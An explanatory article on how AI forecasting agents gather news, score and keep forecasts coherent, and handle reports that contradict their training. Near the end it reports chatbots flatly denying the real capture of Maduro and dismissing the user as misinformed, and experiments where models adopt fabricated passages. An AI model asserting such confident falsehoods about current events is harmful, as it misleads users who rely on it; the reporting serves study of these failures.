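# How AI forecasters and agents stay consistent while news is breaking

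## How an AI forecaster learns what has happened

An AI forecaster is a language model that estimates the probability of future events, such as a central bank raising interest rates next month. The model usually works inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process with prompts, search tools and instructions on when to hand work to other copies of the model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best of these systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. However, professionals kept a statistically insignificant lead over the top bots in the latest tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

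From outside, the process looks like a slow and expensive web search. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking a FutureSearch system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. After two minutes, it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

### Questions, resolution and the Brier score

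A forecasting question names an event, a criterion for deciding whether it happened, and a date by which someone will decide. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes these parts in its definition of the task, because a prediction can't be scored without them. One question from the benchmark ForecastBench was whether, before 2025, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country. The question resolves when its platform declares the outcome. A question with a deadline can resolve yes on any day before then, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline passes. One news report can therefore settle the question months early, and each week without such a report is weak evidence for no.

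The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster's overall Brier score is its average over many questions, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The score rewards honesty because, if an event's true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Some studies use a version for questions with several possible answers, which adds up the squared errors over all of them and produces larger numbers, so scores from different studies often can't be compared directly. Because each answer is scored separately, a forecaster can have a respectable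 average and still give answers that contradict one another.

### Weights, documents and notes

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. Everything the model can state without looking it up comes from them, so its knowledge thins out at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that answers leave out later events unless the model uses tools. Even new models are somewhat out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff in June, and lists a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model. A forecaster built on Claude Haiku 4.5 in September 2026 would have started with knowledge that was 19 months out of date.

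A single date also describes a model's training cutoff only roughly. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, which can differ from the reported cutoff and vary by subject. For example, a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 may have learned the 2022 tax code. One cause is that web crawls contain a good deal of text older than the crawl date. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's stated cutoff and April 2024 as the model's own answer, while the benchmark's tests pointed to February 2023 and December 2024.

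A model's stated cutoff can also be too early. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. The model identified no meeting, but it gave the correct day and city after a prompt told it that its cutoff was November. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October, but a model's own account of its cutoff is poor evidence of where its knowledge ends.

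A model's weights alone are little help in forecasting current questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on open prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs and the price serves as the crowd's probability. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time. To score that badly, it had to be confident in the wrong answer on some questions. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four newer models on 144 questions, and without evidence none of them beat a constant 50% either.

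Retrieval gives a model information missing from its weights by fetching documents and adding them to its input before it answers. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. The prediction market's probability of a release before the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%. A forecaster trained before the announcement could make the same update only by finding a report of it.

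Two AI forecasters researching the same question in the same hour can read different news, because the results depend heavily on the search service. Tao and colleagues gave four commercial search services the same initial queries every two days while questions were still open. Only one in five of the web addresses came from more than one service. Switching services changed the Brier score of the model Gemini 3.8 Flash by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models when they read the same evidence. The results also changed quickly, and 71% of the addresses at the second collection were new.

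An agent needs memory to keep retrieved text, or anything else, beyond the session that fetched it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) defines memory as the ability to keep, organise and selectively recall information across interactions, in a loop of writing, managing and reading. Memory in forecasting agents tends to be simple. In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents could keep a "belief notebook" with their current assessment, the evidence for it and the questions still open. At the next forecast date, the program gave them the notebook and discarded everything else, including the articles.

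Keeping notes reduces a forecaster's research costs and makes its forecasts more stable. The notebook cut research costs by a median of 24% across five commercial models, though it improved the Brier scores of only six of the twelve models that Ye and colleagues tested. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, Gemini's forecasts moved by an average of 0.045 from one collection to the next when it kept notes and 0.084 when it didn't. Without notes, its forecasts moved in the same direction as the market only half the time.

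A note can remain in use after the facts behind it have changed. Before the Norwegian central bank's decision in September 2026, all four models lowered their probability of a rate rise as their notes continued to emphasize softer inflation. The market's probability went up, and the bank raised rates. For agents that act as well as predict, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gives the example of one that retrieves a customer's old address and confidently takes the wrong action.

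### From question to probability

We can follow one forecast through using the Grok question. The system first splits the question into searches. Tao and colleagues had a model write up to four: one for the rule and source that will settle the question, one for the latest news, one for how often similar events happen (here, perhaps, how often AI companies meet their announced dates) and one for reasons the likely outcome might not happen. In the AIA Forecaster, the model chooses its own queries and bases each new one on earlier results. This adaptive searching did better than a fixed list of queries.

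A search typically returns titles, dates and short extracts. Ye and colleagues' agents used a separate tool to open the full article and another to run calculations. The model then reasons over what it has collected and writes down a probability with its justification.

A single run may miss an important article or use the wrong base rate, and a language model's output varies at random. The AIA Forecaster repeats the whole process ten times independently and averages the forecasts. Averaging helps because the Brier score penalizes large errors disproportionately. A system that forecasts 0% or 100% at random scores 0.5 on average, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. Another instance of the model, the supervisor, then looks for disagreements among the ten runs and searches again to settle them. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average only when it reports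 high confidence.

The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, so they apply Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3 and turns 80% into about 92%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.1182, the average of ten runs 0.1140 and the complete system 0.1076. The system submits only the corrected probability and starts from the beginning on the next question.

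*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) notes that people typically query forecasting systems on each question independently. For example, one question might ask whether a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote, and another whether the same candidate will win by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so its probability cannot be higher. But the system runs separate searches, retrieves separate articles and makes ten separate runs for each question. The supervisor reconciles only the ten answers to a single question, so the system never compares its answers across the two questions. If it gives the 5% question a higher probability, a bettor could guarantee a profit by trading on both, which is called a Dutch book.

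Platt scaling, the final correction, can make consistent probabilities inconsistent. If exactly one of three candidates will win and each has a probability of one third, Platt scaling with a factor of √3 lowers each probability to about 23%, so the total falls from 100% to 69%. When Yuan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, violations of the rule that such probabilities add up to one grew by 28%.

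A designer can help a model give consistent answers by showing it several questions together or passing notes from one question to another. Otherwise, consistency depends on the separate runs happening to find similar evidence and weigh it similarly.

### Testing on open questions and on past ones

The most trustworthy way to test a forecaster is to collect its answers to open questions and score them once the questions resolve, because an outcome cannot leak before it exists. Live testing can take months or years, however, and a researcher cannot rerun an old live test on a new model. Most development therefore relies on backtesting, in which the researcher asks questions that have already resolved and tries to hide everything published after a chosen date.

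Attempts to hide the outcome from a forecaster often fail. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through the documents a system reads from leakage through weights that already contain the outcome. Search engines' date filters are a weak defence against leakage through documents, because publishers update pages without changing the date on them. Tao and colleagues reran the searches for 60 settled questions with filters that should have excluded later pages. The results from one service effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions, and even with the best filter the results did so for 43%. Gemini scored 0.080 with the results that leaked most, compared with 0.224 with results recorded while the questions were open.

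The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2025 reusing a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster can deduce that the answer is no from the fact that the question can already be scored in 2025.

ForecastGym stores what search services return while a question is open and replays it to any model later. Forecast-Dojo rebuilds the past from 18.8 million dated news articles. With either one, researchers can give different models the same evidence, which live tests rarely do. But ForecastGym collects results only every two days and Forecast-Dojo filters articles by calendar day, so researchers can't use either to establish what a forecaster could have read three hours after an announcement.

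### What can go wrong when news breaks

An AI forecaster's sources of belief are most likely to conflict during those hours. For example, a system might have been tracking three linked questions on the day of the Grok announcement: whether the model would come out in July, whether it would come out that year, and which company would lead a public ranking of AI models at the end of August.

The system may get the news late, because no search service has indexed a report yet or nobody has scheduled a new forecast, so all its answers stay the same. It may find the report but treat it as false because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Or it may accept the report but update only in part, raising the probability of a release that year while leaving the ranking forecast, or a note about an expected delay, unchanged.

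## What consistency requires, at one moment and over time

Whether a partial update is a mistake depends on how the questions are linked. On the day of the Grok announcement, a forecaster that gave a July release a higher probability than a release that year would have broken the rules of probability, whatever happened next. Leaving the ranking forecast unchanged is harder to judge, because the right revision depends on how likely the new model was to top the ranking once released. The rules can show whether that was a mistake only when combined with other probabilities the forecaster has stated.

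### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability when read together. Three axioms are enough to generate those rules: no probability is negative, a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Most checks on forecasting questions use one of four consequences:

- An event and its complement sum to 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster that puts 0.5 on Trump winning an election and 0.7 on someone else winning it.
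- If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities sum to 1.
- An event is never likelier than another event that it implies, as with a July release and a release that year.
- The probability of B is an average over the cases in which A does and doesn't happen: P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A). Here P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B, meaning its probability if A happens. Textbooks call this the law of total probability.

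The rule for several outcomes is easy to misapply. For example, forecasts for three named candidates can correctly sum to 90% if a fourth might win. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) looked for prices that broke this rule on the prediction market Polymarket. For the early part of their data, they had to check each group of questions against its resolution rules by hand, and they kept only the 51 groups in which exactly one outcome could resolve yes.

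### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

A probability can also serve as a price. A forecaster that gives an event a 40% chance should regard 40 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each at a price the forecaster considers fair, that together guarantee it a loss.

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses a version of this theorem in which forecasts avoid a sure loss exactly when they fit into a single probability distribution over all the possible outcomes.

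One half of the theorem is quick to prove. If the forecasts fit a single distribution, every bet at the forecaster's prices has an expected gain of zero under that distribution. So does any combination of those bets, which means it can't lose in every case. For the other half, we can use whichever rule the forecasts break to choose bets that exploit the violation.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return on a single day. The model put 0.4000 on a return between zero and one standard deviation below zero, 0.3833 on a return between zero and one standard deviation above zero, and 0.8167 on the range that covers both. If contracts were priced at these probabilities, a trader could buy the two halves for 0.7833, sell the whole range for 0.8167 and keep the difference of about 0.033, since the payouts cancel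 wherever the stock ends up. Spread over the three contracts, that is a profit of 0.011 per unit staked. This number also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence, because at least one of them must change by 0.011 or more to make the set coherent.

Few AI forecasters take bets, so the threat of losing money is a weak reason for them to be coherent. Even a gambler with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, or make a sure profit if an opponent takes the wrong side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses these objections and finds it more defensible to treat the argument as a test of consistency, given some substantial assumptions about how beliefs relate to bets. On that reading, the model was inconsistent because it put two prices on the same payoff, whether or not anyone traded.

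Under the theorem, forecasts are either consistent or not, but a language model's answers vary from run to run. Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody should discard an election model because it puts a candidate at 48% in one run and 50% in the next. In practice, the size of a violation matters more than whether one exists, and language models produce some large ones.

### One news report and two forecasts

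Suppose a forecaster follows two questions about a country's leader. A is the event that the leader leaves office by March, and B is the event that someone calls an early election by June. The forecaster gives P(A) = 0.10. It thinks an early election likely if the leader goes, with P(B|A) = 0.70, and unlikely otherwise, with P(B|not A) = 0.10. By the law of total probability:

P(B) = 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.16

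A newspaper then reports that the leader is seriously ill, and the forecaster raises P(A) to 0.60. If the two conditional probabilities still hold, the election forecast should rise as well:

P(B) = 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.46

Now suppose the system reruns only the question about the leader, so B stays at 0.16. It then prices A at 0.60, B at 0.16 and a conditional bet on B given A at 0.70. The buyer of the conditional bet pays 0.70. If the leader leaves, the buyer receives 1 if an election follows and nothing if it doesn't. If the leader stays, the buyer gets the 0.70 back.

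A trader can exploit these prices by buying one unit of B, selling one unit of the conditional bet and selling 0.7 units of A. The trader's gains are:

| What happens | Buy 1 unit of B at 0.16 | Sell 1 unit of B given A at 0.70 | Sell 0.7 units of A at 0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader leaves, election called | +0.84 | −0.30 | −0.28 | **+0.26** |
| Leader leaves, no election | −0.16 | +0.70 | −0.28 | **+0.26** |
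| Leader stays, election called | +0.84 | 0 | +0.42 | **+1.26** |
| Leader stays, no election | −0.16 | 0 | +0.42 | **+0.26** |

At the forecaster's own prices, "the leader leaves and an election follows" is worth 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. An election of any kind must be worth at least that much, but the forecaster sells it for 0.16. The trader's guaranteed gain of 0.26 is the difference. If the trader also sells a unit of the bet on B given not A at 0.10, and sells 0.6 units of A instead of 0.7, the guaranteed gain rises to 0.30, the full difference between 0.16 and the 0.46 implied by the forecaster's other prices.

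The trader needs the conditional probability of 0.70, however. The two headline forecasts alone, 0.60 for A and 0.16 for B, don't allow a Dutch book, because two events with no logical connection can have any pair of probabilities. But together they limit P(B|A) to at most 0.16 / 0.60, or about 0.27. A forecaster that leaves B at 0.16 has in effect cut that conditional probability from 0.70 to 0.27 or less. Someone who sees only the two headline forecasts can't tell whether the forecaster did this deliberately or by oversight.

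### When the news changes the link

The step from 0.16 to 0.46 assumes that the news affects the probability of B only through A. News of the illness raises the probability that the leader will leave, but it doesn't change the probability of B if the leader leaves or if the leader stays. Philosophers call this condition invariance. The update follows Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which keeps the old conditional probabilities and weights them by the new probabilities of A and not A.

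The original 0.70 may not apply in the illness example. It may have come mainly from one kind of departure, such as losing a confidence vote, after which an election is the natural next step. When a leader leaves because of illness, the governing party may install a deputy instead. If an election follows that sort of departure only 30% of the time, the right forecast for B is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.22. The stale forecast of 0.16 is then six points too low, and the mechanical update to 0.46 is 24 points too high. The mechanical update could also be too low, for example if the report included a promise by the deputy to call an election.

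Forecasters have no formula for determining when invariance holds. According to *Dutch Book Arguments*, Jeffrey didn't treat it as a strict requirement and left open when it is reasonable to assume. Checking whether an AI forecaster has updated properly therefore requires asking for its conditional probabilities again after the news, rather than relying only on those it gave before.

### Conditioning and the martingale property

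When the evidence settles A completely, Jeffrey's rule reduces to conditioning, the standard rule for learning from evidence. A forecaster that learns E and nothing else should replace its probability of B with its old conditional probability of B given E. In the example, if the leader resigns and nothing else changes, P(B) should become 0.70.

There is a Dutch book argument for conditioning too, in which the trader places bets at different times. Suppose the forecaster starts from P(A) = 0.10 and P(B|A) = 0.70 but would in fact raise B only to 0.40 on learning that the leader had gone. Before anything happens, the trader sells it three bets at its own prices:

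- a bet that pays 1 if the leader leaves and an election follows, for 0.07;
- a bet that pays 0.70 if the leader stays, for 0.63;
- a bet that pays 0.30 if the leader leaves, for 0.03.

The forecaster has paid 0.73 and loses 0.03 whether or not the leader stays. If the leader stays, the forecaster collects 0.70. If the leader leaves, the forecaster collects 0.30 from the third bet and sells the first bet back to the trader at the forecaster's new price of 0.40, for the same total of 0.70.

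This argument is weaker than the one for coherence at a single moment because, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the trader has to know in advance that the forecaster will move to 0.40. The trader can't exploit a change of mind they couldn't predict. An AI forecaster may be more vulnerable than a person, since anyone with access to the system can give it an invented report of the resignation and see how the forecast changes.

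When a forecaster updates by conditioning, the expected value of its next forecast, given everything it knows now, equals its current forecast. If it expects to be at 0.25 tomorrow, on average, it should already be at 0.25. A sequence of forecasts with this property is a martingale, and an observer can check for the property without knowing what the evidence was. In the example, the forecaster knows that by the end of March it will have learned whether the leader left. Its forecast for B will then be 0.70 with probability 0.10, or 0.10 with probability 0.90, and the average of those is 0.16, its forecast today. This is the law of total probability again, with the two cases now standing for two possible future forecasts.

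The property constrains the average revision, so the most likely revision can still be predictable. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance that the leader leaves by March, with ten weeks to go and the same risk every week. After one quiet week, the forecast should drop to about 9%. That will happen 99 times in 100. The other time, the leader leaves and the forecast jumps to 100%, which balances the small declines. A good forecast on a question with a deadline therefore falls steadily while nothing happens. A forecast that stayed at 10% for nine quiet weeks and then dropped to zero would violate the property, because the small chance of a jump to 100% in the last week would not balance the likely drop.

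For decades, economists have used the idea to judge forecasts. William Nordhaus showed that if each forecast of a quantity makes full use of the earlier ones, the revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) extend this to repeated probability forecasts of a single event. They prove that such a sequence is calibrated, meaning each forecast matches the event's probability given all the forecasts so far, exactly when the forecasts followed by the outcome form a martingale. The *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property to test language models' reasoning.

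Wilkinson and Ferro's result requires each forecast to use at least the information behind the earlier ones. Many AI forecasters don't meet that condition, because they start each forecast with a new search and keep nothing from the last. *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts a similar case about human memory. A woman who had spaghetti last night is 99% sure of it today. In a year she will have forgotten, and since she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, she will put the probability that she had it that night at 10%. She can predict that revision but shouldn't act on it now. A system that loses an important article between Monday and Tuesday can drift in the same predictable way, even if it reasons faultlessly from the information it has.

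### How much a forecast should move

The martingale property restricts the direction of revisions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived from it a restriction on their size. They define the movement of a series of forecasts as the sum of the squared changes, and the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster that updates correctly:

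expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

The proof is short. If a forecast goes from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)], which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′). Since p′ equals p on average, the difference is zero on average. No uncertainty is left once a question resolves, so the expected total movement from a first forecast p to resolution is p(1 − p).

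Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The probability that both land heads starts at 0.25, so expected movement should be 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time, the first toss is tails and the forecast falls to 0, a movement of 0.0625. The other half of the time, it rises to 0.50 and then goes to 0 or 1, a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, though no single path has that value.

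For the same reason, one path of forecasts proves almost nothing. Suppose the election forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.46 on news of the illness, falls to 0.10 when the leader recovers and stays past March, and reaches 0 when June ends without an election. Its movement is 0.09 + 0.1296 + 0.01 = 0.2296, about 1.7 times the initial uncertainty of 0.1344. A perfect forecaster would leave the same record whenever a leader fell ill and recovered and no election followed, so the excess doesn't establish overreaction. That forecaster's movement would be below the initial uncertainty when little happened, and the two would balance on average.

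A single forecast path is evidence against the forecaster only if it swings wildly. If a correct forecaster starts at 50%, their movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and reaching 2.69 takes about eleven swings between 25% and 75%. Too little movement in one path is never evidence of a mistake. A forecast that climbs from 50% to 100% in a hundred equal steps has a movement of only 0.0025, but it may be entirely correct if, for example, a candidate wins by getting through each day of the campaign without a disaster.

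The comparison becomes informative over many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand human forecasters of geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Excess movement suggests that forecasters overreact to news or forget what they knew before, while too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first view. The test can't detect errors in updates that start at 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero, so a forecaster that always went from 50% to 75%, whatever the news, would pass.

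Random variation is a bigger problem for AI forecasters. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise in measured beliefs adds twice its variance to movement at every revision, so a rational agent appears to overreact. If a system's answers scatter around its underlying estimate with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each revision adds 0.005. Thirty daily revisions add 0.15, more than all the movement the election question should produce. Evaluators have to average several runs, or estimate the noise and subtract it, before drawing any conclusion about overreaction.

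### Contradictions that come only from timing

Two forecasts can conflict even though each was right at the time. Suppose the system forecasts the election at 13:00 and gives 0.16, the illness becomes public at 14:00, and at 14:05 the system puts the leader's departure at 0.60. A table of its latest answers at 14:10 shows the pair of numbers that the trader exploited above. The system may still be consistent, because it made the two forecasts on different evidence. The test is to ask both questions again, along with the conditional one, on the same evidence. If the election forecast is now 0.46, the earlier one was just out of date. If it is still 0.16 and the conditional probability is still 0.70, the system is contradicting itself.

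Prediction-market researchers have faced the same problem. If one contract sold at 0.60 and its complement at 0.35, buying both looks like a guaranteed profit, but the trades may have taken place minutes apart. Gebele and colleagues note that completed trades don't show which prices were available at the same time, so they rebuilt the lists of standing offers, update by update. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) likewise compares prices across platforms only on synchronized snapshots.

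The distinction removes a large share of apparent contradictions. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, tracked standing offers for 173 basketball games. They found 37 occasions when the two sides of a single market together cost less than $1. Of these, 30 came after the game had ended, when active traders had left and only old orders remained. They also compared markets on which team would win with markets on whether it would win by more than a set margin. After excluding post-game cases, they found 290 contradictions between these markets. All but 11 arose during play, mostly in the last minutes, when one basket can shift both probabilities sharply. The median contradiction lasted 16 seconds.

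Those 290 were real, because a trader could have dealt at both prices at the same moment. An old forecast, by contrast, comes with a date, and nobody has to treat it as a current offer. It becomes a real contradiction when the system, or someone relying on it, keeps using the 13:00 number as current after 14:00. Forecasts with identical timestamps can also contradict each other, for example when two runs start in the same minute, only one finds the report of the illness, and the system issues both answers as its current view.

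### Consistency and accuracy

Coherent forecasts can be badly wrong. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, yet nobody can make a Dutch book against it. More realistically, a forecaster that never hears about the illness still gives 0.10 for the leader's departure and 0.16 for the election, and those numbers fit its conditional probabilities.

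A coherent forecaster that missed the news can even be less accurate than an incoherent one. Suppose the right probabilities after the news are 0.60 for A and 0.46 for B. The avoidable part of a forecast's expected Brier score is its squared distance from the right probability. Averaged over the two questions, this is (0.25 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.17 for the forecaster that missed the news and (0 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.045 for the one that updated A but forgot B. The rules of probability can show that at least one of the second forecaster's numbers is wrong, but not which one is out of date. It could therefore become coherent again by moving A back to 0.10, which would undo its correct update.

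Incoherence is useful evidence because it proves an error before any question resolves. As Yuan and colleagues point out, forecasts that break the rules of probability can't all be correct. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set is guaranteed to reduce their total squared error, but not the error on each question. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to an event and 0.3 to its complement. The nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2. If the event happens, the correction lowers the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.08, but the error on the question of whether the event happens rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the total falls from 1.30 to 1.28.

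## When a model's training contradicts today's news

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. An Associated Press story by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) is timestamped 8:35 that morning, US Eastern time. A little before nine, the magazine WIRED asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

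Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the two wrong answers. ChatGPT's answer included "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity's answer was that credible reporting didn't support the premise of the question, and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that Claude and Gemini avoided the mistake.

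An AI forecaster that reacted as ChatGPT did might have put 2% on Maduro being in US custody by the end of January, for a Brier score of 0.96. Its forecasts could still have been coherent, with matching low probabilities on every linked question. To avoid the mistake, a system has to recognize that a question may concern events after its training cutoff, decide to search, find and read a good report, and give that report more weight than what seemed plausible from its training.

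### Deciding to search

WIRED called ChatGPT's wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes this explanation. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Marcus, who got correct answers a couple of hours after WIRED's test, suspected that OpenAI had patched this particular problem by hand, but he gives no evidence.

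The later test shows that the cutoff alone can't explain the error, but it doesn't show which step failed on the morning of the raid, when there was far less coverage to find than on 5 January. ChatGPT may not have searched at all, or it may have found only older pages because the search service had not yet indexed the new ones.

Live search costs money and slows the answer, so chatbots don't use it for every question. An automated routing system uses signals from the prompt and its context to decide which tools a question needs. Companies don't disclose how their systems make this decision. According to the Tow Center, the model can wrongly infer that its training data is enough. This is hard for the model to judge because it has to use its existing knowledge to work out whether that knowledge is out of date. A question about today's weather obviously needs a search, but a question about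 why something happened can look like a trick when nothing in the training data suggests that it did.

Something like that seems to have happened at Perplexity. Spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the question had triggered a "likely fraud" flag. The Tow Center interprets this to mean that the system spent less computation on the question and may have fallen back on stale data. If so, the system researched the event less because it was surprising, when it should have researched it more.

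Chatbots answer questions about the day's news much more accurately when they can search. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots for 14 days on multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from each day's BBC stories. On questions from the US and Canada service, accuracy was between 89% and 97% with search and between 51% and 61% without it. Without search, Grok 4 went from about one wrong answer a day to 12 out of 25. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%, so the models could often infer a plausible answer without search. They can do this for an ordinary development in a familiar story, but not for a raid that nobody expected.

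The designer of an AI forecaster can start every run with a search and state the current date in the prompt, so that the model doesn't decide whether to search. But the model usually still chooses the queries. On the morning of 3 January, a search for Venezuela's election calendar could have missed the raid, while a search for the latest news about Maduro would have been more likely to find it.

### When memory and documents disagree

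*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a taxonomy with three kinds of disagreement that a system can face after a search: a retrieved document can contradict what the model learned in training, retrieved documents can contradict one another, and the model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, so that its answer to a question changes with the wording. The Maduro question could have produced all three, for example if a search had returned both that morning's AP story and an encyclopedia page that still listed Maduro as president.

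Inconsistent knowledge is common because training data covers many years. The data may include thousands of articles that name one office-holder and a few hundred that name the successor. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open-weight models could produce the newer fact but gave the older one by default. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. Adding a date is therefore easy and useful, but it can only bring out facts that were in the training data. For this morning's news, the date can signal that the model needs to search.

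Research has found that when a document conflicts with a model's training, the model can err by relying too much on either one. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models often favor what they learned in training over the text they are given, and that the effect of a conflict depends on the task. Copying a fact from a passage takes little background knowledge, but forecasting is more like reviewing literature published after the training cutoff, which requires the model to combine new information with old.

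*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments in which a passage was less likely to change a model's answer if the fact in question changes over time or is disputed. These two traits predicted a model's resistance better than how well known the fact was. This is a problem for forecasting, which is largely about facts that change, such as who holds an office or when a product will come out.

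In a newer and larger experiment, however, models accepted false passages far too often. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave six models 3,629 questions about dated events, about half from before the models' cutoffs and half from after. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage supporting the true answer and another, of similar length and style, supporting a false one. The basic prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed if that conflicted with the passage. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer.

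| Model | Before cutoff, true passage | Before cutoff, false passage | After cutoff, true passage | After cutoff, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.9% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 42.7% | 86.9% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 85.8% | 33.9% | 86.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

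On events from before the cutoff, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini could use their own knowledge to reject many of the false passages, but on later events they mostly could not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the passage's answer equally often whether it was true or false. The experiment's design partly explains these results, because each passage came without a source and the model could not look for another passage. All of these models are also older than the ones forecasters can now use. Still, the experiment isolates the case where a model has only one fluent report about something it has never heard of.

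Telling a model to be careful with a passage can make its answers worse. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that asked the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, relevant, consistent and trustworthy, and then to answer from it or abstain. On events from before the training cutoff, o4-mini's acceptance of false passages rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. A well-written false passage can be relevant and consistent, so it passes the check, and the prompt then has the model treat it as the authority.

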